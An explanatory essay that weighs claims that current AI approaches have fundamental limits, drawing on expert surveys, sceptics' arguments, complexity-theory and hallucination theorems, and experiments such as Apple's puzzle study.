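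### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

Journalists made the result simpler and stronger. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes the question correctly in its text, but its headline replaces "current AI approaches" with "language models". A New York Times passage, reproduced in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Around the Corner?*, omits the word "scaling" and reports that more than three-quarters of respondents thought today's methods were unlikely to lead to AGI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from Nature, presents the question as whether neural networks alone will be enough and reports that "the vast majority said no". A headline on the news site Futurism said the industry was pouring billions into a "dead end".

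Each change is small, but a reader who sees only the last version would think scientists had found a barrier. Many respondents may well believe there is one, but they were not asked. A method that cannot reach AGI by itself may also still be an important part of a system that does.

An online forum post from 2025 uses the figure to help support a very confident forecast. The writer puts the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1% and mentions early on that around three-quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up language models will lead to AGI. The writer names the survey but doesn't rely on it alone. The writer also argues that predictions about self-driving cars and the automation of radiology failed, that benchmarks favor tasks a computer can grade, that current systems need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and that the supply of training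 data may run out.

An estimate of 0.1% has to rest mostly on those arguments, because the survey doesn't support anything close to that. Even if the 76% all thought scaling had no chance, the other 24% would have to average about 0.4% for the overall average to be 0.1%, and those respondents did not even call success "unlikely". The post's seven-year deadline justifies a lower number than the survey's open-ended question does, but the possibility of new methods justifies a higher one.

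### What a forecasting panel expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer a new survey each month, giving numbers and dates. The organizers chose the kind of people policymakers would consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. They also put the same questions to superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

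In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. If building AI gave people special insight into its future, the forecasts of computer scientists and industry staff should have differed from the others. But the economists may have taken their opinions from computer scientists, so the similarity doesn't prove that technical knowledge is useless. Nearly all the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than those of the leaders of the top AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates between 2026 and 2029.

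LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) is the survey most directly about limits. Between August and September 2025, 277 experts predicted what percentage of the panel's experts would agree at the end of 2030 that each of seven problems is a "serious cognitive limitation" of the best AI systems. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the organizers built the list from the limitations panelists had most often named in their own words.

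| Limitation | Median prediction | Range of the middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Generalization | 50% | 25–60% |
| Embodiment (acting in the physical world) | 50% | 30–75% |
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |

These percentages are predictions about a future opinion poll, though they are easy to misread as probabilities that the limitations will last. An expert who is certain that AI will still generalize badly in 2030, but expects colleagues to be evenly split, should answer 50%. A serious limitation can also be temporary.

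Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with a consensus that AI has hit a barrier. Reasoning and hallucination are two of the most common subjects of claims about AI's limits, yet the median expert expected most colleagues to stop seeing them as serious problems within about five years. Predictions about embodiment varied widely, with the lowest tenth below 20% and the highest tenth above 90%.

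The panelists' reasons help explain the spread. Those with low predictions thought that more computing power, more data and added tools would be enough. Those with high predictions often wrote that AI needs "entirely new architectures". Few were optimistic about metacognition, which here includes knowing what one doesn't know and teaching oneself new skills. One panelist admitted not knowing how to solve it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A roboticist pointed to the shortage of data from robots in the real world. These are serious engineering arguments from people who can be held accountable for them, but LEAP's summary of the reasons doesn't mention a proof that any of the seven limitations is permanent.

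Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as an affordable system that outperforms a top professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens at all, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying these figures by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

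The same survey asked experts to predict the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The best result when the survey opened had been 1.5 hours, so most of the rise that the experts expected by December had already happened. Because this question specifies a number and a date, its outcome can eventually show whether the experts were too cautious, which isn't possible with a question about "never".

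### The leading sceptics and their opponents

LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible but that predicting text is the wrong way to reach it, because text holds only a small part of what people know about the world. A young child learns how objects behave by watching and handling them, mostly before learning to read. LeCun wants AI to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data. This model would predict the consequences of possible actions in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable details, and the system could then plan by comparing those consequences. LeCun also argues separately that errors build up in generated text, but the case for world models doesn't depend on that argument.

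The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks are good at cases similar to their training data and unreliable outside it. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, the explicit rules and logic found in ordinary computer programs. Many researchers sympathize. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered on reasoning thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, although it is unclear what "50% symbolic" means.

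Scientific American describes an experiment that favors Marcus's approach. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system that recognizes objects with a neural network and then uses a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether one object is behind another. According to Mao, a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, whereas the combined system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. That is a large practical advantage, but because the pure network also reached 99%, the experiment is evidence of greater efficiency rather than of something neural networks cannot do.

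Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues more cautiously that a high score on a reasoning test does not establish that a model has the ability being tested, because the model may have used shortcuts that the test's designers didn't think of. She would like researchers to test AI more the way psychologists test infants and animals, by varying the task and looking at how the responses change. This is also good advice for people who believe AI has limits, because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

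The sceptics may be right that language models are not enough, but their agreement is weaker than it looks, because they disagree about what is missing and can't all be right about that. Marcus wants to add symbolic methods to neural networks. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for 2024, told Nature that adding a symbolic, hand-made element is "probably a mistake". Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods which exploit more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten those built on human insight, and people who believe in scaling often quote it. But Sutton also criticises language models, arguing that they imitate human text when they should be learning from the results of their own actions.

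The best counterargument is that "current approaches" keep changing. Developers have added reinforcement learning, chains of thought, tools and memory to language models without waiting for a new paradigm, and each addition has removed some failures that looked fundamental. Brodsky interviewed Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher who led the AAAI report. Rossi's example of a clear limitation of deep learning was that models that solve Olympiad problems still fail at arithmetic schoolchildren can do. Rossi may still be right about AGI, but Mohsenvand's test of newer models shows that this example no longer holds.

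Supporters of this view can also point to harder mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, as Live Science reported in September 2026 in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. That is evidence against the claim that language models cannot reason, but not against every form of scepticism. A year earlier, one LEAP panelist had written that AI could be expected to become superhuman in "formal closed-system domains" such as mathematics and code, but that robust informal reasoning about the messy open world would probably still need new architectures. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the first part of that prediction well. Testing the second part would require looking at work where no program can check the answer.

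Part of this dispute is about labels. AlphaGo, the Google system that beat a Go grandmaster, used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, and Scientific American counts it as combining neural and symbolic methods. By that standard, a chatbot that writes and runs a Python program is also partly symbolic, so Marcus can count its successes as a vindication, while an AI company can count them as progress with current approaches. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Nature, "I'll do anything that makes my robots better," and forecasters can take the same attitude and set aside the question of who gets credit.

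### What the public thinks a chatbot does

Most people with opinions about AI's limits have never seen these arguments. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, surveyed adults about what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Nearly half thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and about a fifth thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

Someone with either picture in mind could reasonably conclude that a chatbot can't solve a problem nobody has solved before. They would be reasoning correctly from a false premise rather than relying on imagined experts, so explaining how a language model generates text might do more to change their mind than asking them for a source. The same mistake can also make people too trusting, because they wouldn't expect a system that looks up exact answers to invent a court case.

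In the LEAP surveys, the public expected slower progress than experts on most questions, but didn't seem especially convinced of AI's limits. When members of the public predicted what share of experts would see a serious problem in 2030, their median was between 25% and 35% for each of the seven limitations, as if they saw little difference between them. For generalization, embodiment and metacognition, their predictions were lower than the experts' own.

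## What mathematical proofs about transformers establish

Computer scientists have proved many theorems about what transformers cannot compute. A theorem is the strongest basis for claiming a limit, because no better model or cleverer prompt will refute it. But it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and people who repeat the conclusion often leave those assumptions out.

Most of these theorems treat a transformer as a device that reads a string of symbols and answers yes or no. The usual question is whether any setting of the weights would let a transformer with a fixed number of layers answer correctly for strings of every length.

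### Parity and hard attention

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any single bit changes the answer. Critics of the perceptron, an earlier kind of neural network, used the problem in 1969.

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer with hard attention cannot solve parity at every length if it answers immediately after reading its input. Under hard attention, each attention head takes information only from the position with the highest score. The models companies release use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions.

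Suppose, for example, that a network has one layer and one head, which attends to the first 1 in the string. The string 10110 has three 1s. Changing the middle bit to 0 leaves two, but the head still attends to the same first bit, so the network gives the same answer for both strings and must be wrong about one of them.

Adding heads and layers lets the answer depend on more bits, but Hahn proved that no fixed number of them is enough to compute parity for strings of every length. For any such network, someone can fix a small share of the bits, say a tenth, at values that capture the attention of the first layer's heads, so that each head depends on only a few bits. Repeating this for every layer leaves an answer that depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits, where *c* depends on the network but not on the length of the string. In a long enough string, some of the remaining bits therefore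 have no effect on the answer. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings.

The theorem is about a single fixed network as its input strings grow longer and longer. Hahn pointed out that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that gets every string up to that length right, and wrote that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations".

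Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention. If the network's operations are smooth enough, flipping one bit in a string of length *n* changes the output by an amount proportional to 1/*n*. The network could still be right every time, but the probability it assigns to the right answer would approach 50% as strings get longer. Hahn also explained that a stronger result would be hard to get, because a proof that soft attention cannot evaluate logical formulas perfectly would settle a famous open problem in computer science.

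### One string, worked twice

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a two-layer soft-attention transformer that solves parity at every length in a single pass. They chose its weights by hand.

1. The network puts a marker at position 0, so the five bits are at positions 1 to 5 and there are six positions in all. Attention in the first layer averages over all six. Three of them hold a 1, so every position receives the number 3/6.
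2. Each position compares this number with its own position divided by six. Only position 3 matches, and it stores a flag of size 1/6. The other positions store 0.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The network subtracts the second head's result from the first. Because the flag is at an odd position, the difference is positive, which means "odd".

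When the number of positions *n* is even, the difference has size 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², where *c* sets how strongly the heads favor their positions. With *c* = 1 and six positions, this is 0.042, which the output layer converts to a probability of 51.1%. For a string of 99 bits, the probability is within 0.004 percentage points of 50%. Hahn predicted this loss of confidence, but the answer is still right. The network made no errors when Chiang and Cholak ran it on strings of up to 1,000 bits. They also proved that an idealized form of layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, can make the network arbitrarily confident. Hahn's bound doesn't apply to that form, which is not smooth in the sense the bound requires.

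If the transformer may write before it answers, it can go through the string from left to right and write a running bit, which is 1 if it has seen an odd number of 1s so far.

| Step | Running bit before | Next bit of the string | Running bit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last running bit is 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Each step depends on only two bits, however long the string is, so even hard attention can compute it. A hard-attention transformer can therefore solve parity if the system includes the text the network writes for itself, but not if the system is only the network answering in one pass.

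A proof that suitable weights exist does not mean that training will find them. Chiang and Cholak knew that such weights existed for parity, but could not train a transformer to solve it. Hahn and Rofin explain why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). When the answer depends on every bit, a small change to good weights ruins the result, and this sensitivity increases as the strings get longer. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), a chain of thought greatly reduces it. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a version of parity in which only some of the bits count. They proved that ordinary training needs a great many updates when it uses only the final answers, but that a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if training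 also supplies the correct intermediate parities. This limit therefore belongs to a way of training, as does the one in the multiplication experiment by Bai and colleagues.

Specialists drop the conditions too. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper by Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, summarizes Hahn's result as showing that transformers of constant depth cannot recognize parity. The summary omits the condition of hard attention, and Chiang and Cholak's network shows that the claim is false without it.

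### Shallow circuits and an unproved assumption

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a theorem that covers soft attention, which makes it more relevant to real models. The proof compares transformers with circuits, in which simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT pass bits from the input to the output. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length *n*, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially, for example like *n*² or *n*³. These circuits may also use threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1.

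Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers, uses at most a constant multiple of log *n* bits for each internal number, where *n* is the length of the input, and answers as soon as it has read the input.

The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, layer by layer. Most operations in a layer turn a few short numbers into another short number. Since numbers of this length can take only polynomially many values, a circuit of depth 3 can encode the whole table of answers. Attention also adds up *n* numbers, which threshold gates can do at a fixed depth *a*. The circuit for a transformer with *d* layers then has depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*, whatever the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

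Parity is inside TC0, because threshold gates can count, so this theorem does not limit transformers on parity. People usually cite harder problems, such as simulating any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A standard example is tracking the order of five cups while somebody swaps them. These problems are as hard as any in a class called NC1, whose gates take only two inputs each but whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input.

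The proof that no transformer meeting the assumptions can follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps depends on TC0 and NC1 being different classes, which nobody has proved. Similarly, these transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly if TC0 differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (August 2026), lists that question as open too. Complexity theorists overwhelmingly believe that these classes are different, and a forecaster has good reason to believe them. But the accurate claim is that these transformers cannot do the tasks unless a widely held conjecture is false, and people rarely include that condition when they describe AI's limits.

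Two other conditions matter more in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the result applies only to large enough inputs, so a transformer may easily solve short cases of all these problems. They also say that a model that can read its own previous output falls outside their formal setup, so the result does not cover any chatbot that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

"The Parallelism Tradeoff" suggests, as speculation, that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer might have similar limits. Transformers are efficient to train because they process all positions at once. If that same parallelism limits what they can compute, this would be a reason to expect trouble from scaling networks that answer without intermediate steps. But developers can get around the tradeoff by having a model take more steps when it is used, and they have done so.

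### What a chain of thought adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much chain-of-thought steps add to what a transformer can compute depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

| Steps written before the answer | What such a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory of about log *n* |
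| About *n* | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and every problem that a Turing machine can solve in about *n* steps, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² steps |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can do at least as much by constructing one that simulates such a machine and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, but it can reconstruct the tape's contents from these tokens. Attention adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, then finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol it wrote. The running bit in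 the parity example is the simplest case of this method.

Conversely, they showed that an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer. A transformer that takes *t* steps makes *n* + *t* passes, each looking back over at most *n* + *t* positions, so the total work is roughly (*n* + *t*)². A transformer that takes a polynomial number of steps therefore can't solve any problem outside P.

This theorem supports people who doubt that transformers have a structural limit on reasoning, but it has conditions. The construction uses an idealized form of attention and a modified normalization step. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. A problem that takes *n*³ steps would need a billion tokens for an input of length 1,000. Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions.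 Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with ordinary soft attention can imitate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be as long as necessary.

Transformers can also get more steps without writing text, by running the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews results showing that these looped transformers can also carry out polynomial-time computations.

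In November 2026, Le and colleagues proved that for any reasonable budget of at least *n* steps, a slightly faster-growing budget lets transformers solve strictly more problems. For example, transformers can solve some problems in about *n*^1.01 steps that they can't solve in any constant multiple of *n* steps.

Their proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which says that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Combined with the known simulations between transformers and Turing machines, the theorem shows only that transformers can solve more problems in *t*⁹ steps than in *t*. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding the input with meaningless symbols. A padded input is longer, so the same number of steps is smaller relative to its length. If two nearby step budgets were equally powerful, padding would make the next budget up equally powerful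 too, and so on until *t* and *t*⁹ steps were equally powerful, which the first result rules out.

So no fixed budget of this kind is enough to solve every problem. But the theorem doesn't identify any problem that people need solved and that exceeds such a budget. Every other computer has the same kind of limit under the time hierarchy theorem, published in 1965.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

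Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that every language model that runs on a computer will hallucinate. They define the truth as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible prompt. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one prompt.

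The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It starts with a numbered list of all the models under consideration, at every stage of training, and a numbered list of all possible prompts. Model 0 gets prompt 0, model 1 gets prompt 1, and so on. The correct answer to each prompt is then defined as something other than what the model with the same number wrote, so every model is wrong about at least one prompt. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each prompt differs from the outputs of all the models up to that number. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about prompt 5 and every later prompt, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

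The proof is valid, and it establishes that no model can learn every computable function. But it defines the correct answers as ones the models did not give, so they have nothing to do with who won an election or which drugs interact. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. It follows that every model will fail at some conceivable task, but not that anyone will ever want that task done.

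In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues accept the theorem and strengthen it by giving a single definition of correct answers under which every possible language model errs on infinitely many prompts. They then prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can still be as small as anyone likes. The two results are compatible because infinitely many prompts can together be extremely rare. Suppose a model gets every prompt of up to a million characters right and every longer one wrong. It errs on infinitely many prompts, but if only one prompt in a billion exceeds a million characters, users will almost never see an error.

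This reassurance is also limited, because the proof requires some advance knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. It also assumes nothing about the structure of language, so "enough" data could be far more than exists. Suzuki and colleagues have shown that diagonalization cannot explain the errors users see, but not that developers can eliminate those errors. They also found that a journalist had already applied such results more widely, citing them as a reason why hallucinations "can't be stopped".

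A forecaster needs to know how often a model will be wrong about things people ask, and statistical theorems come closer to establishing that. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala point out that a model which gives every string a positive probability obviously has some chance of producing a falsehood, so they looked for a minimum rate. They found one for models whose probabilities match the text they learned from. Their definition of truth is technical. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on text from Wikipedia counts as hallucinating in this framework exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

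*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) shows that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, because a model that could do the first could be used to do the second. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular birthday cannot work it out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model at the end of its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

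When Kalai and co-authors asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year. But their analysis of such errors does not depend on transformers or on predicting the next word, so it isn't evidence of a flaw in the transformer architecture. A model can also avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and co-authors think models so often guess instead because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. In Xu and colleagues' framework, "I don't know" usually counts as an error too, because each prompt has only one correct output.

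### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any machine learning method and collect as many examples of human behavior as the method has time to use. The engineer wants a program of limited size that behaves like a person at least slightly more often than chance. The paper proves that no method can reliably find such a program in a feasible amount of time, unless a large family of notoriously hard problems has fast solutions. It concludes that this kind of learning will not produce human-like AI in the near future.

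The proof relies on other researchers' earlier result that it is hard to distinguish data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. A learning method that always worked would make this easy, because one could run it and check whether the program it produced predicted new examples. Since the task is hard, no such method exists.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method can learn every possible pattern of behavior, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, but an engineer only needs a method that can learn the human pattern. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of how the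 biases of particular learning systems make some patterns much easier for them to learn than others.

This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a forecast. The theorem's reasoning would also make learning to recognize cats in photographs intractable, since no method can learn every possible way of labeling photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has proved human behavior is one of the easy cases. Whether it is remains open, and experience with real learning systems is better evidence on that question than the theorem.

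### "Fundamental limits" in one package

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) combine several of these arguments in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They claim that five fundamental limitations restrict what scaling can achieve: hallucination, context compression (making poor use of long inputs), reasoning degradation, fragile document retrieval, and poor alignment between text and other media such as images. They fairly describe their framework as "proof-informed", but readers can easily mistake this for "proved".

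The five claims are not equally well supported. Mohsin and colleagues reuse the diagonal argument for hallucination and call the problem pervasive, which that argument cannot show. They are right that a finite model cannot store every rare fact, but neither can an encyclopedia, and a model that can search the web doesn't need to. They attribute part of the trouble with long inputs to positions that are rare in training, and part of the trouble with reasoning to an objective that rewards completing patterns. These may be accurate diagnoses of current models, but different training might remove both problems, so neither diagnosis is a theorem about what transformers can do. Anyone who cites the title as proof of five permanent barriers is claiming much more than the paper establishes.

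### Questions to ask of an impossibility theorem

Someone who hears that a theorem rules something out can usually work out what the theorem means for a forecast by asking five questions. The answers to most of them are in the paper's abstract and list of assumptions.

- Which class of models does it cover? A result about hard attention or a single pass may not apply to any product on sale, while a result about all computable models gives no reason to prefer one architecture to another.
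- Which inputs does it concern? "Fails on some input" is compatible with never failing on an input that anybody would type, and "fails at large enough lengths" may refer to lengths that never come up.
- Is it about the worst case or the typical case? To forecast an error rate, one needs a theorem or a measurement that says how common the bad cases are.
- Which resources does it hold fixed? Layers, numerical precision, written steps, training data and tools can all change between now and the date of the forecast. If the result also depends on an unproved conjecture, the forecaster should know which one.
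- Would people fail the same test? Nobody can tell at a glance whether a string of 200 bits has an odd number of 1s, though anyone can work it out with a pencil. If human thought is computable, diagonalization applies to people too, and they still manage to practice medicine and keep accounts.

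## Arguments from how language models work and from tests they fail

Most claims about what language models cannot do are not backed by a theorem. Some people reason from how a model works, as in "it only predicts the next word, so it can't reason". Others point to a test that models failed and conclude that models of this kind will always fail it. Both kinds of argument can contain evidence, but each needs an extra premise that people often leave unstated.

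### "It only predicts the next word"

A language model does predict the next token, but that describes the format of its output, which doesn't reveal the computation behind it. Quattrociocchi's argument about truth has the same weak step. Suppose a model has to continue the text "48,273 × 9,154 =". The only way to predict the next digits reliably is to work out the product. This doesn't show that any particular model can multiply, but it does show that predicting the next token sometimes requires multiplication, so calling a model a next-token predictor doesn't rule out that it can multiply.

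The argument therefore needs a reason why producing one token after another should lead to failure. LeCun has offered one in talks since 2023. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of being a mistake that makes the answer wrong. If mistakes are independent and cannot be undone, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The table shows this probability when *e* is one in a thousand, and how it changes if the model notices and repairs 99% of its mistakes.

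| Length of answer | Right if no mistakes are repaired | Right if 99% are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100,000 tokens | practically never | 37% |

An answer of 10,000 tokens contains ten mistakes on average. If the model corrects 99% of them, an average of 0.1 mistakes per answer remains, so about 90% of answers are correct.

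A model that corrects some of its mistakes can write longer answers before going wrong. But at any fixed rate of uncorrected mistakes, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain one, so a weaker form of LeCun's argument holds. The formula alone doesn't show how long an answer that takes, because the length depends on the rate of uncorrected mistakes, which researchers have to measure and developers can reduce.

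The assumption that mistakes are independent also matters. Suppose a model writes answers of 1,000 tokens, and one answer in ten contains ten mistakes while the rest contain none. The average is still one mistake per thousand tokens, but 90% of the answers are right, instead of the 37% expected if mistakes were independent.

Some mistakes also probably aren't fatal, especially in a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in such chains had almost no effect on models' answers to math questions. A mistake in one of those steps would do little harm. LeCun's argument is strongest for tasks in which every token must be right and the model doesn't go back to fix mistakes, such as writing out a long list of moves in a puzzle.

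### Languages that people could not learn

In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a 2023 essay with two co-authors, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, and took this as a sign that they merely find patterns. In Chomsky's theory, an inborn faculty lets children learn some languages and makes others unlearnable. The rules of human languages apply to phrases nested inside other phrases. A rule that depends only on word count, such as putting "not" at the end of any sentence with an odd number of words, would belong to an impossible language.

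To test the claim, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. The models did worse as the languages became more impossible. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, ran a similar experiment with two altered versions of English. One reversed the word order of every sentence, and the other added a negation to the end of sentences with an odd number of words and to the beginning of those with an even number. The table gives the final loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words that come next.

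| Language | Trained on 10,000 simple sentences | Trained on about 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.83 | 2.81 |
| Negation placed by word count | 1.63 | 2.73 |
| Reversed English | 1.81 | 3.54 |

GPT-2 did worse on reversed English with both sets of text. Reversing a sentence destroys no information, so a perfect predictor would do equally well in either direction. The gap must therefore come from how GPT-2 learns. LSTMs, older networks that read one word at a time and keep a running memory, showed only small differences between the three languages. So transformers seem to learn some real languages more readily than some impossible ones. But Wang and Ma trained only one model in each condition, and a second run could give different numbers.

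The word-count rule is closer to Chomsky's idea of an impossible language. GPT-2 predicted this language much less well than English after training on 10,000 sentences, but about equally well after training on 100 million words. The second result doesn't show that GPT-2 learned the rule, because the loss is averaged over all the words and each altered sentence contains only one added word. A model that couldn't predict where the negation goes could still score well on long sentences.

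Wang and Ma chose a small model partly because they expect much larger ones to learn impossible languages through memory alone. If they are right, Chomsky's claim could be true of the models people use today even if it is false of GPT-2.

Even then, the claim would be weak evidence about what AI can do. A system that can learn every human language and some others is more flexible than a person, at least in this respect. The claim matters to linguists who want to know whether language models can help explain how children learn to speak, but it gives forecasters no reason to expect AI to fail at a particular task.

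### Apple's four puzzles

Arguments from failed tests at least begin with something that models could not do. In a famous example published in June 2025, Apple researchers gave models four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., *The Illusion of Thinking*).

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
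| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides in a row with one empty space, only sliding or jumping forward | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

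Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles instead of published math problems because models may have seen the published problems during training. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought, and compared DeepSeek-R1, which writes one, with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure.

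On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as or better than models with one, and used fewer tokens. A long chain of thought helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. This happened at around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, while in River Crossing the models mostly failed with three pairs.

Two other findings seemed to show that the puzzles' difficulty was not the only problem. As the puzzles grew, the models' chains of thought got longer, then shorter near the point of collapse, although the models had plenty of tokens left. And even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle, the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The paper suggests that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

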